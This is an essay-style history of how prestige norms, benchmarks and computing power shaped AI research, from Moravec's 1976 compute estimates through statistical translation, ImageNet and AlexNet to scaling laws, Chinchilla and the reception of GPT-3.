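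They also doubt that reviewers can recognise transformative work in advance. They point to a survey of 72 highly cited ecologists, only four of whom had realised at the proposal stage that their work would be transformative. They think the demand for novelty also changes how researchers describe their work. People who build computer models of the whole human mind commonly give each slight variation a catchy new name, hoping that reviewers will see it as fundamentally new. This makes it very hard to work out how the models relate to one another.

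Cooper and Licato accept that conferences and funders can't support every idea. But they would not use transformative potential even to break ties, except in programmes set up for that purpose, with trained reviewers who must justify their judgements.

Cooper and Licato's argument is plausible but largely untested. Most of it concerns grants, and it relies on funders' stated policies, historical examples and research on other fields. They do not compare AI conferences that penalise incremental work with ones that don't. Besides novelty, they say, AI researchers are used to requiring new models to beat existing ones on established benchmarks. A truly new approach may need years of improvement before it can do that, so this demand could also keep out unusual ideas.

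### Koch and Peterson's account

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, treat this second demand as the important one. They argue that funders turned AI into a field that pursued benchmark scores, and that this eventually favoured ever-larger models. If they are right, the field's reward system helped bring about scaling. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives and old publications. They also searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences, for keywords related to five approaches to AI. From this they estimated how quickly new papers on each approach appeared.

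The history of the field's prestige norms has three periods. In the first, from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, most leading researchers worked on symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave a few of them large grants with few conditions. The leaders disagreed about what intelligence was, and their computers were only powerful enough to test the rival theories on toy problems. With no agreed way to measure progress, they gained attention through impressive demonstrations and bold promises. Funding collapsed in the 1980s when the promises failed.

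The second period began with Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager who had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to see what the money achieved. In 1985 he proposed a competition in which teams would run their programs on speech recordings they had not seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

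According to a BBN scientist, linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", and a reviewer in 1988 was similarly scornful of statistical translation. The contests let researchers settle the dispute without first agreeing on what counted as good science. Competitions spread to other areas, and Koch and Peterson say state-of-the-art scores eventually replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main conferences.

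The third period runs from 2012 to 2021. AlexNet's score persuaded researchers that larger networks were worth building, and companies such as Google and Facebook had the data and computers to build them. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding more data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Academics had a similar reason for caution, because the safest way to get a record score was to make a small change to the current best system.

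### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson's publication data show the field narrowing only in the third period. During the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks each had supporters, and several were fashionable for a time. They were about equally accurate with the small datasets and slow computers then available, so researchers could also choose between them based on mathematical guarantees, simplicity or ease of interpretation. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other approaches stayed roughly flat, so the other approaches made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

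Benchmarks coexisted with varied approaches for about 25 years. The variety declined only after larger datasets and faster chips gave one approach a clear advantage. Researchers might have moved to it under any system that valued results, and the paper counts can't show how much benchmarks contributed. The counts also use only five broad categories, so they miss any variety within neural networks, which covered a great deal of research by 2018.

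The claim about conference acceptance is plausible too, but Koch and Peterson don't support it with acceptance records. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind quoted in Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, also said that a paper is more likely to get published if its algorithm beats a benchmark than if it explains how the software works. However, Koch and Peterson go too far in describing the field as organised around a single value. The highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues coded stress several values, including novelty.

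Funders may also be less responsible for the benchmarking norm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) agrees that DARPA had the authority and money to establish it. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives an important role to David Aha, who as a graduate student created a public collection of datasets that other researchers began to use as benchmarks. Many of the language-technology researchers who appear in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing quickly. Some saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once researchers could no longer do so through personal contacts. DARPA probably started the practice in speech recognition, but researchers elsewhere had their own reasons to adopt it.

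### Scores for publication, methods for esteem

The two accounts are compatible if a good score helped a paper get published and a new method helped it win admiration. An essay republished by the Michael Dukakis Institute, *too many ai researchers think real world problems are not relevant*, blames a "hyperfocus on novel methods" for the many papers that report tiny improvements on benchmarks. An author can meet both demands by making a small change to an existing system that raises its score a little.

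This division between publication and esteem is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the prizes or lecture slots that different kinds of papers received. AlexNet is a partial exception. Its design was mostly old, but it improved the score enough to earn its creators great esteem.

The kind of work that earned credit also changed over time. Until the late 1980s, researchers earned it mainly for ambitious theories and striking demonstrations. In the 1990s and 2000s they increasingly needed good benchmark scores, but theory still carried weight. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who won a NeurIPS prize in 2017 for a paper from 2007, recalled that the conference's "rigor police" had kept them honest about their mathematics. Before 2012, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many researchers thought deep networks were impractical to compute and lacked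 theoretical elegance. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), remembers "a lot of stigma" that began to lift only after striking benchmark results. From then on, researchers could earn credit for larger networks that scored well.

Benchmarks may explain some of the earlier neglect of scaling. Before ImageNet, larger networks gained so little on small, fixed datasets that even researchers who cared only about scores, rather than new methods, would have had little reason to reward scaling. Researchers later got around this limit by first training a network on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then adapting it to a particular benchmark.

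There is only partial evidence that new methods earned researchers more credit than scaling. Machine-learning researchers rewarded new methods, and at least two major conferences told reviewers to mark down incremental work. But none of this evidence compares papers on new methods with equally good papers on scaling, so it can't show how large the difference in credit was. The norm also seems to have weakened quickly once the results were clear, since research on neural networks began growing rapidly within about a year of AlexNet. It could help explain why so few people tried very large networks before 2012, but it explains later doubts about scaling less well.

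## Disputes over computing power, 1976 to 2012

AI researchers argued about computing power long before anyone trained a very large network, and some wrote down their reasons while the outcome was still unknown. These documents are the kind of evidence needed for the belief link.

### Moravec and McCarthy

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, finished an essay arguing that the field's computers were about a million times too slow. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, started from human vision, because biologists had studied parts of it in detail. The estimate has four steps:

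1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated the eye's output as a picture of a million pixels.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as detecting edges. Moravec therefore assumed a thousand operations per picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
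4. A PDP-10, a typical computer at a major AI laboratory, needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. That is about a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full-sized picture would take 160 seconds.

Matching human vision would then take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this roughly tenfold, to "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents", because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. A second estimate, based on how often the brain's neurons can switch on and off, made the whole brain about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. Both figures involve a lot of guesswork. The first depends on the visual cortex computing as intensively as the retina, and the second on a neuron being a simple switch.

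Moravec thought this shortage had distorted the field's research. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but that no available machine could run them. Researchers therefore looked for solutions that needed less computing power, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". Moravec compared this to designing a perfect aeroplane from first principles. With a strong enough engine almost anything will fly, and it is easier to learn aerodynamics once you have a bad aeroplane. More computing power would likewise let researchers test rival schemes.

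Moravec's explanation was mainly a lack of resources. He called the search for economical methods "honorable scientific endeavor" and did not accuse anyone of chasing prestige.

McCarthy's written reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is in a computer file dated 17 days after the essay. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", but conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted.

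McCarthy also proposed a test based on Moravec's figures. By those figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model, the KL-10, could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

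This is a good objection because it separates having a working program from running it fast enough, and Moravec had no working program. But the test doesn't measure how much computing it takes to find the program. The networks that eventually did well at vision learned from huge numbers of pictures. At nine hours per picture, a KL-10 would have needed about 1,400 years to go once through the 1.4 million pictures in the ImageNet competition. In 1976 the field lacked both ideas, as McCarthy said, and computing power, as Moravec said.

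A simple prestige explanation doesn't fit this exchange well. The student, who presumably depended more on other people's approval, believed in the importance of computing power, while McCarthy, the famous professor, doubted it. Two people are weak evidence, and Bourdieu would have expected an established scientist to defend the standards that had made his name. But McCarthy gave technical reasons for his doubts, and some of them were correct.

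Belief in computing power did not make Moravec a good forecaster either. In the essay, he predicted that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy enough of it to put human equivalence "within reach". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that by the mid-1980s he had pushed the date back, expecting a $10,000 computer with the required power in about 2020 or 2030. He also recalled that colleagues in the 1970s had considered his estimate of the power required "horribly pessimistic". McCarthy held what Moravec called the orthodox view, that AI needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. So in the 1970s someone who believed that AI needed vastly more computing power could seem less hopeful about it than someone who didn't.

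### Why chess programs got the big machines

According to Moravec's *AI's Sudden Boil*, the price of a computer used in AI research fell from the equivalent of millions of dollars in 1960 to a few thousand in 1990, but the power available to a single program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Laboratories had used the savings to buy more computers rather than faster ones. Many users shared each of the early machines, so spending per researcher fell less than these prices suggest. Still, the shortage of computing power was probably partly the laboratories' choice.

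Computer chess was the main exception. According to Moravec, the game's prestige was why large computer companies lent their most powerful machines and researchers built special chess hardware. Prestige could therefore attract a great deal of computing power as well as discourage its use, at least when a contest was famous and had an obvious winner.

Researchers seem to have admired the method less than the goal. According to Sutton, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed when a machine used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Those who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played.

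The second objection is about taste, but the first was a factual claim and was at least partly right. Computer Go took another 20 years to succeed, and according to Sutton its success depended on learning through self-play as well as on search. Learning had played only a small part in the 1997 chess program.

### "The crude force of computers"

In the late 1980s most work on machine translation relied on rules that came from linguistics. A team at IBM tried to do without them. Its leader, Frederick Jelinek, had worked on speech recognition since 1972, and the team now treated translation in the same way, as a problem of recovering a message from a garbled signal. To translate a French sentence F, the program pretends that someone first thought of an English sentence E and that it came out as French. It then looks for the English sentence that maximises

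P(E) × P(F | E)

The first factor is the probability of E as a piece of English. The second is the probability that a translator given E would produce F. A word-for-word rendering in the wrong order might have a high second factor but a low first one.

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) explained how the team estimated these probabilities. For the first factor, they counted how often one English word followed another. In a separate demonstration, they jumbled the words in 38 short sentences and had a similar model, based on runs of three words, put them back in order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and preserved the meaning of another eight.

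For the second factor they needed translated text, and the Canadian parliament had plenty, because the law requires its proceedings in both English and French. The team extracted about three million pairs of sentences and used 40,000 of them in their first experiment. Nobody had marked which French word corresponded to which English one, so the program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these guesses to weigh the possible ways of matching the words in each pair of sentences, revised its guesses based on the weighted matches, and repeated the process.

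The program learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also learned "bravo" as the most likely French translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!" A linguist might take this as proof that the program understood nothing, but the IBM team saw it as a correct summary of the data.

The team submitted its first results to COLING, a large conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek quoted part of an anonymous review, dated March 1, 1988, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, his 2009 speech accepting a lifetime achievement award. The reviewer wrote that researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, that "the crude force of computers is not science", and that the paper was "simply beyond the scope of COLING".

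This is unusually direct evidence for the credit link. The reviewer doubted that the method would work, but "not science" and "beyond the scope" are judgements about what deserves a place in the field, and better translations might not have changed them.

The reviewer's history was also wrong. The review cites a book by John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, but Hutchins (1995) described researchers turning to statistical methods in the early 1950s, when computers had little memory and linguists could offer little help. Brown and colleagues thought the early researchers had given up the approach for theoretical reasons, but that the real obstacles were weak computers and too little machine-readable text.

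Jelinek called the review a rejection, but COLING published the team's paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (1988), in that year's proceedings, presumably because the organisers or other reviewers disagreed with it. The team also presented *A Statistical Approach to French/English Translation* (1988) at a conference in Massachusetts three weeks after the date of the review, and a paper with the same title in Pittsburgh that June. The review is evidence of a hostile attitude, but the reviewer evidently couldn't suppress the research.

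The team's employer may have mattered more than any reviewer. According to Jelinek, IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that customers would eventually have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested that recognising speech would use a lot of it. A university department had no such reason to favour methods that needed a lot of computing power. This fits the idea that people who depended less on academic credit were freer to try such methods. However, IBM's researchers also had better machines than most academics, and Jelinek and one of his main colleagues had trained in information theory, the source of the garbled-signal idea.

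Opinion changed quickly. Mitchell's history of the dispute, *Whether Something Works*, describes a 1992 conference in Montreal whose organisers already sensed the field moving towards statistics. By then each side held the other in contempt. Robert Mercer of IBM gave a talk asking whether the rule-based approach was a cargo cult or just snake oil. Yorick Wilks, speaking for the other side, predicted that IBM would need to borrow ideas from linguistics to improve its results. IBM's own paper at the conference already described rearranging sentences according to familiar grammatical rules, because this made the statistics work better.

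The statistical approach was winning respect before it was clearly the better way to translate, and some doubts about its performance were still reasonable. In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) accepted that the statistical system had done better than many sceptics expected, but reported that it had not equalled SYSTRAN, an established translation program. Mitchell adds that the tests of the time compared machines with other machines rather than with human translators, and that researchers expected users to get used to "crummy" output.

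### Data against algorithms

By 2001 statistical methods were common in language research, but researchers still compared them on small collections of text. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to build a better grammar checker. Before inventing a new algorithm, they decided to try giving existing ones much more data.

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied how well programs could learn to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so researchers can get training examples for this task with almost no effort. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, while earlier studies had used less than a million. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew tenfold, all the way up to a billion words.

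| Words to tell apart | Accuracy after 1 million words | Accuracy after 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then, than | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| among, between | 81.8% | 90.2% |

The extra data removed about two thirds of the errors for the first pair and nearly half for the second.

The comparison between algorithms was more awkward for the field. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reported that the worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The ranking also changed with more data, and a very simple program that mostly remembered which words had appeared next to each other went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. Many papers of the time reported that a new method slightly outperformed the others on a standard dataset. Banko and Brill saw no reason to think such results would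 hold with more data, and advised researchers to put less effort into comparing algorithms and more into collecting text.

They also showed how an honest researcher could have come to the wrong conclusion. Their plot of accuracy against the amount of data seemed to be levelling off in the range up to a million words, and someone looking at it might reasonably have expected little from adding more data. The gains only became obvious over a much wider range.

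The average amount of training text in papers at a workshop devoted to very large collections was essentially the same in 2000 as in 1995, while the amount of text online had grown enormously. Banko and Brill thought nobody had looked at larger collections because the field had standard datasets and new ones were expensive to label. For most tasks, someone has to mark the right answers by hand. They calculated that checking the part of speech of a billion words one at a time would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, though much less if software could pick out the likely mistakes.

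In these papers, accuracy depended on labels and methods as well as the amount of data. When Banko and Brill let their programs label new text themselves, accuracy improved for a while and then fell. For "then" and "than" it rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent and dropped back to 95.9 as they kept adding text. In a sample of the errors that one algorithm still made after a billion words, 42 percent came from sentences in which the nearby words it looked at did not settle the answer. Fixing those errors required a better method rather than more data of the same kind.

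### From ImageNet to AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li made a similar bet on data in computer vision, and colleagues told her it was a bad career move. In 2007, after she had spent a few months on ImageNet, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and that the trick was to "grow with your field" rather than leap ahead of it (quoted from Li's memoir in Understanding AI). This advice was about fitting in, and it would have made sense even to someone who expected the dataset to be useful.

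Colleagues questioned whether the algorithms of the day could benefit from a dataset as large as ImageNet, which had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li's earlier dataset, which many vision researchers used, had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. Li's group first planned to have students check the ImageNet pictures, but worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Online workers hired through Amazon did it in two years, with three people looking at each picture, and paying them used up nearly all of the laboratory's money.

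For a while the doubters seemed to be right. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet competition in 2010, and the winner, which used support vector machines, was only slightly better than existing work. In 2011 there were fewer entries, and the winner barely improved on the previous year's result. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was "too much for most algorithms to handle". The results of those two years showed that a large dataset did little for the methods most people were using.

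Andrew Ng, then at Stanford, was meanwhile testing what happened when networks got bigger. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter from late 2024, Ng recalls that Yoshua Bengio advised him around 2008 to work on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Bengio was a leading neural-network researcher, so his advice can't have come from the usual prejudice against neural networks. Small experiments by Ng's colleagues Adam Coates and Honglak Lee persuaded him otherwise. They trained several kinds of model at different sizes, and in each case the larger versions did better. Ng presented a chart of the results in 2010, and says it was the main reason he started Google Brain, a research group whose first goal was to scale up deep learning.

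Ng is recalling the disagreement after being proved right, and he doesn't give Bengio's reasons. Bengio may have thought that bigger networks wouldn't work, or that scientists had more worthwhile things to do. But the chart suggests that a university group could get evidence for scaling at modest cost two years before AlexNet.

Investors also doubted the value of general computing on graphics chips. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that made it possible, in 2006. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and the company's board worried about the share price. Hinton told a conference in 2009 that a thousand machine-learning researchers should buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused. Investors had no academic reputations to protect, so prestige norms can't explain their doubts, although those doubts were mostly about whether the product would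 sell rather than about AI.

In 2012 AlexNet combined the large dataset with a large network and graphics chips, which trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, LeCun stood up in the audience and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision.

The timing helps separate lack of means from the other explanations. Earlier researchers could not have trained such a network. But Ng's group presented work on training networks with graphics chips in 2008, and ImageNet became public in 2009. For about three years, a few people with a modest budget could have done what Krizhevsky and Sutskever did, yet no one entered a deep network in the first two competitions. Some of the delay was surely technical, because the chips were hard to program and the team had to get a large network to train properly.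 The rest probably came from doubt or lack of interest. If prestige norms held back large networks in vision after the means existed, they did so for at most about three years rather than for decades.

### After AlexNet

Machine-learning researchers who had built careers on other methods now had to decide whether to switch. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at the two conferences until 2022. It scored how closely the wording of each person's new papers resembled that of their earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

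After 2013, researchers who stuck with their old topics published slightly more papers, but those papers received fewer citations. The effect was small. A paper ten points more similar to its researchers' earlier work ranked about 1.8 points lower in citations, on a scale where 100 is the top. Previously successful researchers and long-standing teams adapted more slowly, as one would expect if reputation makes people reluctant to change.

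*Persistence Paradox* also reports that researchers with less impact in one year tended to have more in the next, and interprets this as influence passing to new people. This interpretation is less convincing because the analysis compares researchers with their own average, so an unusually good year will tend to come before a worse one even if nothing in the field has changed.

In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and other supporters of deep learning founded the ICLR conference because, according to *Persistence Paradox*, they felt a need to separate themselves from the wider machine-learning community. In Bourdieu's terms this was subversion, because they set up a conference with new judges instead of trying to please the existing ones. Over the following decade, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML became more like those at ICLR.

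### Sutton's interpretation and the replies

In March 2019 Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a system, seen progress level off after some early gains, and eventually been far outperformed by a general method that could use much more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computing power.

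Sutton's explanation overlaps only partly with one based on prestige. He mentions "psychological commitments" to one approach or the other, and thinks researchers found the lesson bitter because a "favored, human-centric approach" had lost. He doesn't mention reviewers, prizes or jobs.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successful systems still contained a great deal of human knowledge, which had merely moved elsewhere. People designed networks like AlexNet to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computing power. People also choose the training procedure and label the pictures, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity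 and electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

Brooks was right about the hidden work, and Sutton acknowledged in his essay that vision networks build in convolution, the design feature in question. But the two were partly answering different questions. Sutton wanted to know which methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper, and a method can do that even if people put a lot of effort into it. Brooks also thought that relying on budgets only very large companies could afford was "not a sustainable model" for progress. Companies later paid for much larger systems, starting with GPT-3 the next year, so this warning has held up less well than his point about design.

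Neither of them dealt with how Sutton had chosen the examples. All four are areas where computing power had succeeded by 2019, so they can't show how often the approach succeeds. To find out, someone would have to list problems in advance and count those where researchers applied a lot of computing power and gained little. The history above includes some disappointments, such as the first two ImageNet competitions and the programs that labelled their own text. A supporter could answer that these researchers hadn't yet found the right general method, or hadn't gone far enough. That may well be true, but Sutton's claim is about "the long run" and has no time limit, so almost no failure could count against it.

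The examples also share a clear measure of success. A game has a winner and a transcript can be right or wrong, so more computing power has a definite result to improve. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, suggested that the lesson holds where the score researchers are trying to raise matches what they want, as in speech recognition and vision. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* quotes a passage in which Bailey contrasts these with vaguer goals, such as "solving intelligence".

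Sutton also simplifies the history of speech recognition. Statistical methods won decisively in the contests of the late 1980s, rather than in the 1970s competition he describes. Jelinek did consider a statistical program clearly the best of the government-funded systems of the 1970s, but the other participants used templates and handwritten rules, and the funder declared the whole project a success.

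The anecdotes about prestige have the same weakness as Sutton's examples. Jelinek read out a hostile review at an award ceremony because the reviewer had turned out to be wrong, and people remember the advice of Li's mentor and of Bengio for the same reason. Other reviews presumably dismissed expensive, computing-heavy projects and were right, but nobody has a reason to quote them. Banko and Brill's figures on training text are less vulnerable to this bias, because they averaged over the papers in a workshop's proceedings, regardless of who turned out to be right. The figures show that a whole research community left most of the available text unused for at least five years, but not how much of that was due to prestige and how much to the price of labels.

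## Scaling laws and the reception of large language models

Banko and Brill had measured the gains from more data on one narrow language task. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu made similar measurements for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained good existing networks in each area on samples of different sizes, starting with a small fraction of the data and roughly doubling it each time, and searched for the network size that suited each sample. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

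In every area the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Theorists had mostly derived values of −0.5 or −1 for β, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data when β is −0.5, but about 225 times as much (2^(1/0.128)) when β is −0.128, the figure for translation.

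A better network design lowered the error curve without making it steeper. For translation, a design that cut the error by a tenth would therefore help about as much as using 2.3 times the data. Hestness and colleagues wrote that the search for new designs can produce "insights and publications" but often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and they presented data and computing power as a less risky complement. So a company might reasonably invest in scaling while a doctoral student looked for a new design, even if both accepted the same results.

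"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) called it "widely believed" that training larger models on more data improves accuracy. By then, people who trained deep networks probably disagreed less about whether scaling helped than about how far the gains would continue and whether they were worth the price.

### From computing power to loss

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended these measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured each model's loss. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The overall loss is the average across tokens, which would be zero for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1.

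The loss followed a power law in each of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, as long as the other two were not in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Adjusting a transformer's proportions could therefore achieve little, though the result is weaker evidence about entirely different designs.

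The formula for computing power shows what this meant for GPT-3. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives roughly the usual figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts this into a formula that it credits to the GPT-3 paper:

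loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

loss = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73

A thousand times more computing power multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048), or about 0.72:

loss ≈ 1.73 × 0.72 ≈ 1.24

Kaplan and colleagues' own version, (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, gives almost the same results, 1.76 and 1.25. A model with a loss of 1.73 typically gives the right token about an 18 percent chance, and a model with a loss of 1.24 gives it about 29 percent.

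Gwern's essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3, but this comparison mixes units. The 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats (natural logarithms). GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. By the formula, the next thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by slightly more than a quarter.

### Where the formulas stopped

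*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues were similarly careful. They knew that the loss must level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that two of their formulas conflicted at very large sizes. Their most efficient training runs needed only slightly more data as computing power grew, so at some point the formula for computing power gave a lower loss than the formula for data allowed.

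The two curves met at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, although Kaplan and colleagues thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected their formulas to fail at or before that point, and speculated that a model might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. The loss of 1.24 is well beyond that point. GPT-3, announced four months later, used more than a third of the computing power at which the curves met. A close reader who believed the whole paper could therefore have expected the gains to run out soon after GPT-3.

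*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the trend continued through that model with at most a slight departure.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little training data. They advised spending most additional computing power on model size, so that with ten times the power, a developer would make the model about five times larger but use only twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the power.

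DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing power as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, and it beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. It used about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 used fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's computing power would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

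For two years, even researchers who believed strongly in scaling trained models that were too large for their data. They could have used the same computing power better, but finding out how took hundreds of training runs, which few universities could have paid for.

### What the loss left out

Nobody could use these formulas to predict whether a model with a loss of 1.73 could add. Wei's breakdown into small tasks suggests that very different changes can produce the same average loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" with one that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character because pronouns make up so little of the text.

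Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvements in the loss might hide what seem like qualitative changes in capability. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

The most surprising ability in GPT-3 was few-shot learning. A user puts solved examples of a task into the prompt, usually 10 to 100, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. GPT-2 had done this badly, correctly answering only 4 percent of the questions in one test of general knowledge. Brown and colleagues thought the ability might improve with model size, as the loss did, and trained eight models to test this, the largest of them GPT-3. Few-shot performance improved with size, and did so faster than performance without examples. They had offered this only as a plausible hypothesis, though, and had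 not predicted scores for particular tasks.

The results varied a great deal from test to test, even though they came from a single model with a single loss.

| Test | GPT-3 with examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Ending of a short story (StoryCloze) | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.3% | 85.6% |
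| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) | 29.9% | 44.5% |

Most of the earlier systems had the advantage of fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, often with thousands of examples. Readers who cared about generality could be amazed that one model did so well without it, while those who mainly compared scores could see a hugely expensive model that lost on three of these five tests.

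### How researchers and bloggers reacted

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear of misuse. That month the blogger Scott Alexander called it a step towards general intelligence, partly because it had picked up skills that nobody had set out to teach it. For example, OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from the training data, yet GPT-2 learned some translation from the 10 megabytes of French that remained. In January 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in The Gradient, an online magazine, that GPT-2 wrote fluently without any reliable understanding of the world, and that the field should invest in other approaches.

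That spring, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, published an unusually specific argument against scaling. They pointed out that a recent language model with 17 billion parameters was only 1.5 percent better on LAMBADA than another with 8 billion. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

The GPT-3 paper quoted this and reported new results in response. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 76 percent on LAMBADA, 8 points above the previous best, and with examples it scored 86.4 percent. Part of the test was in GPT-3's training data, but Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference.

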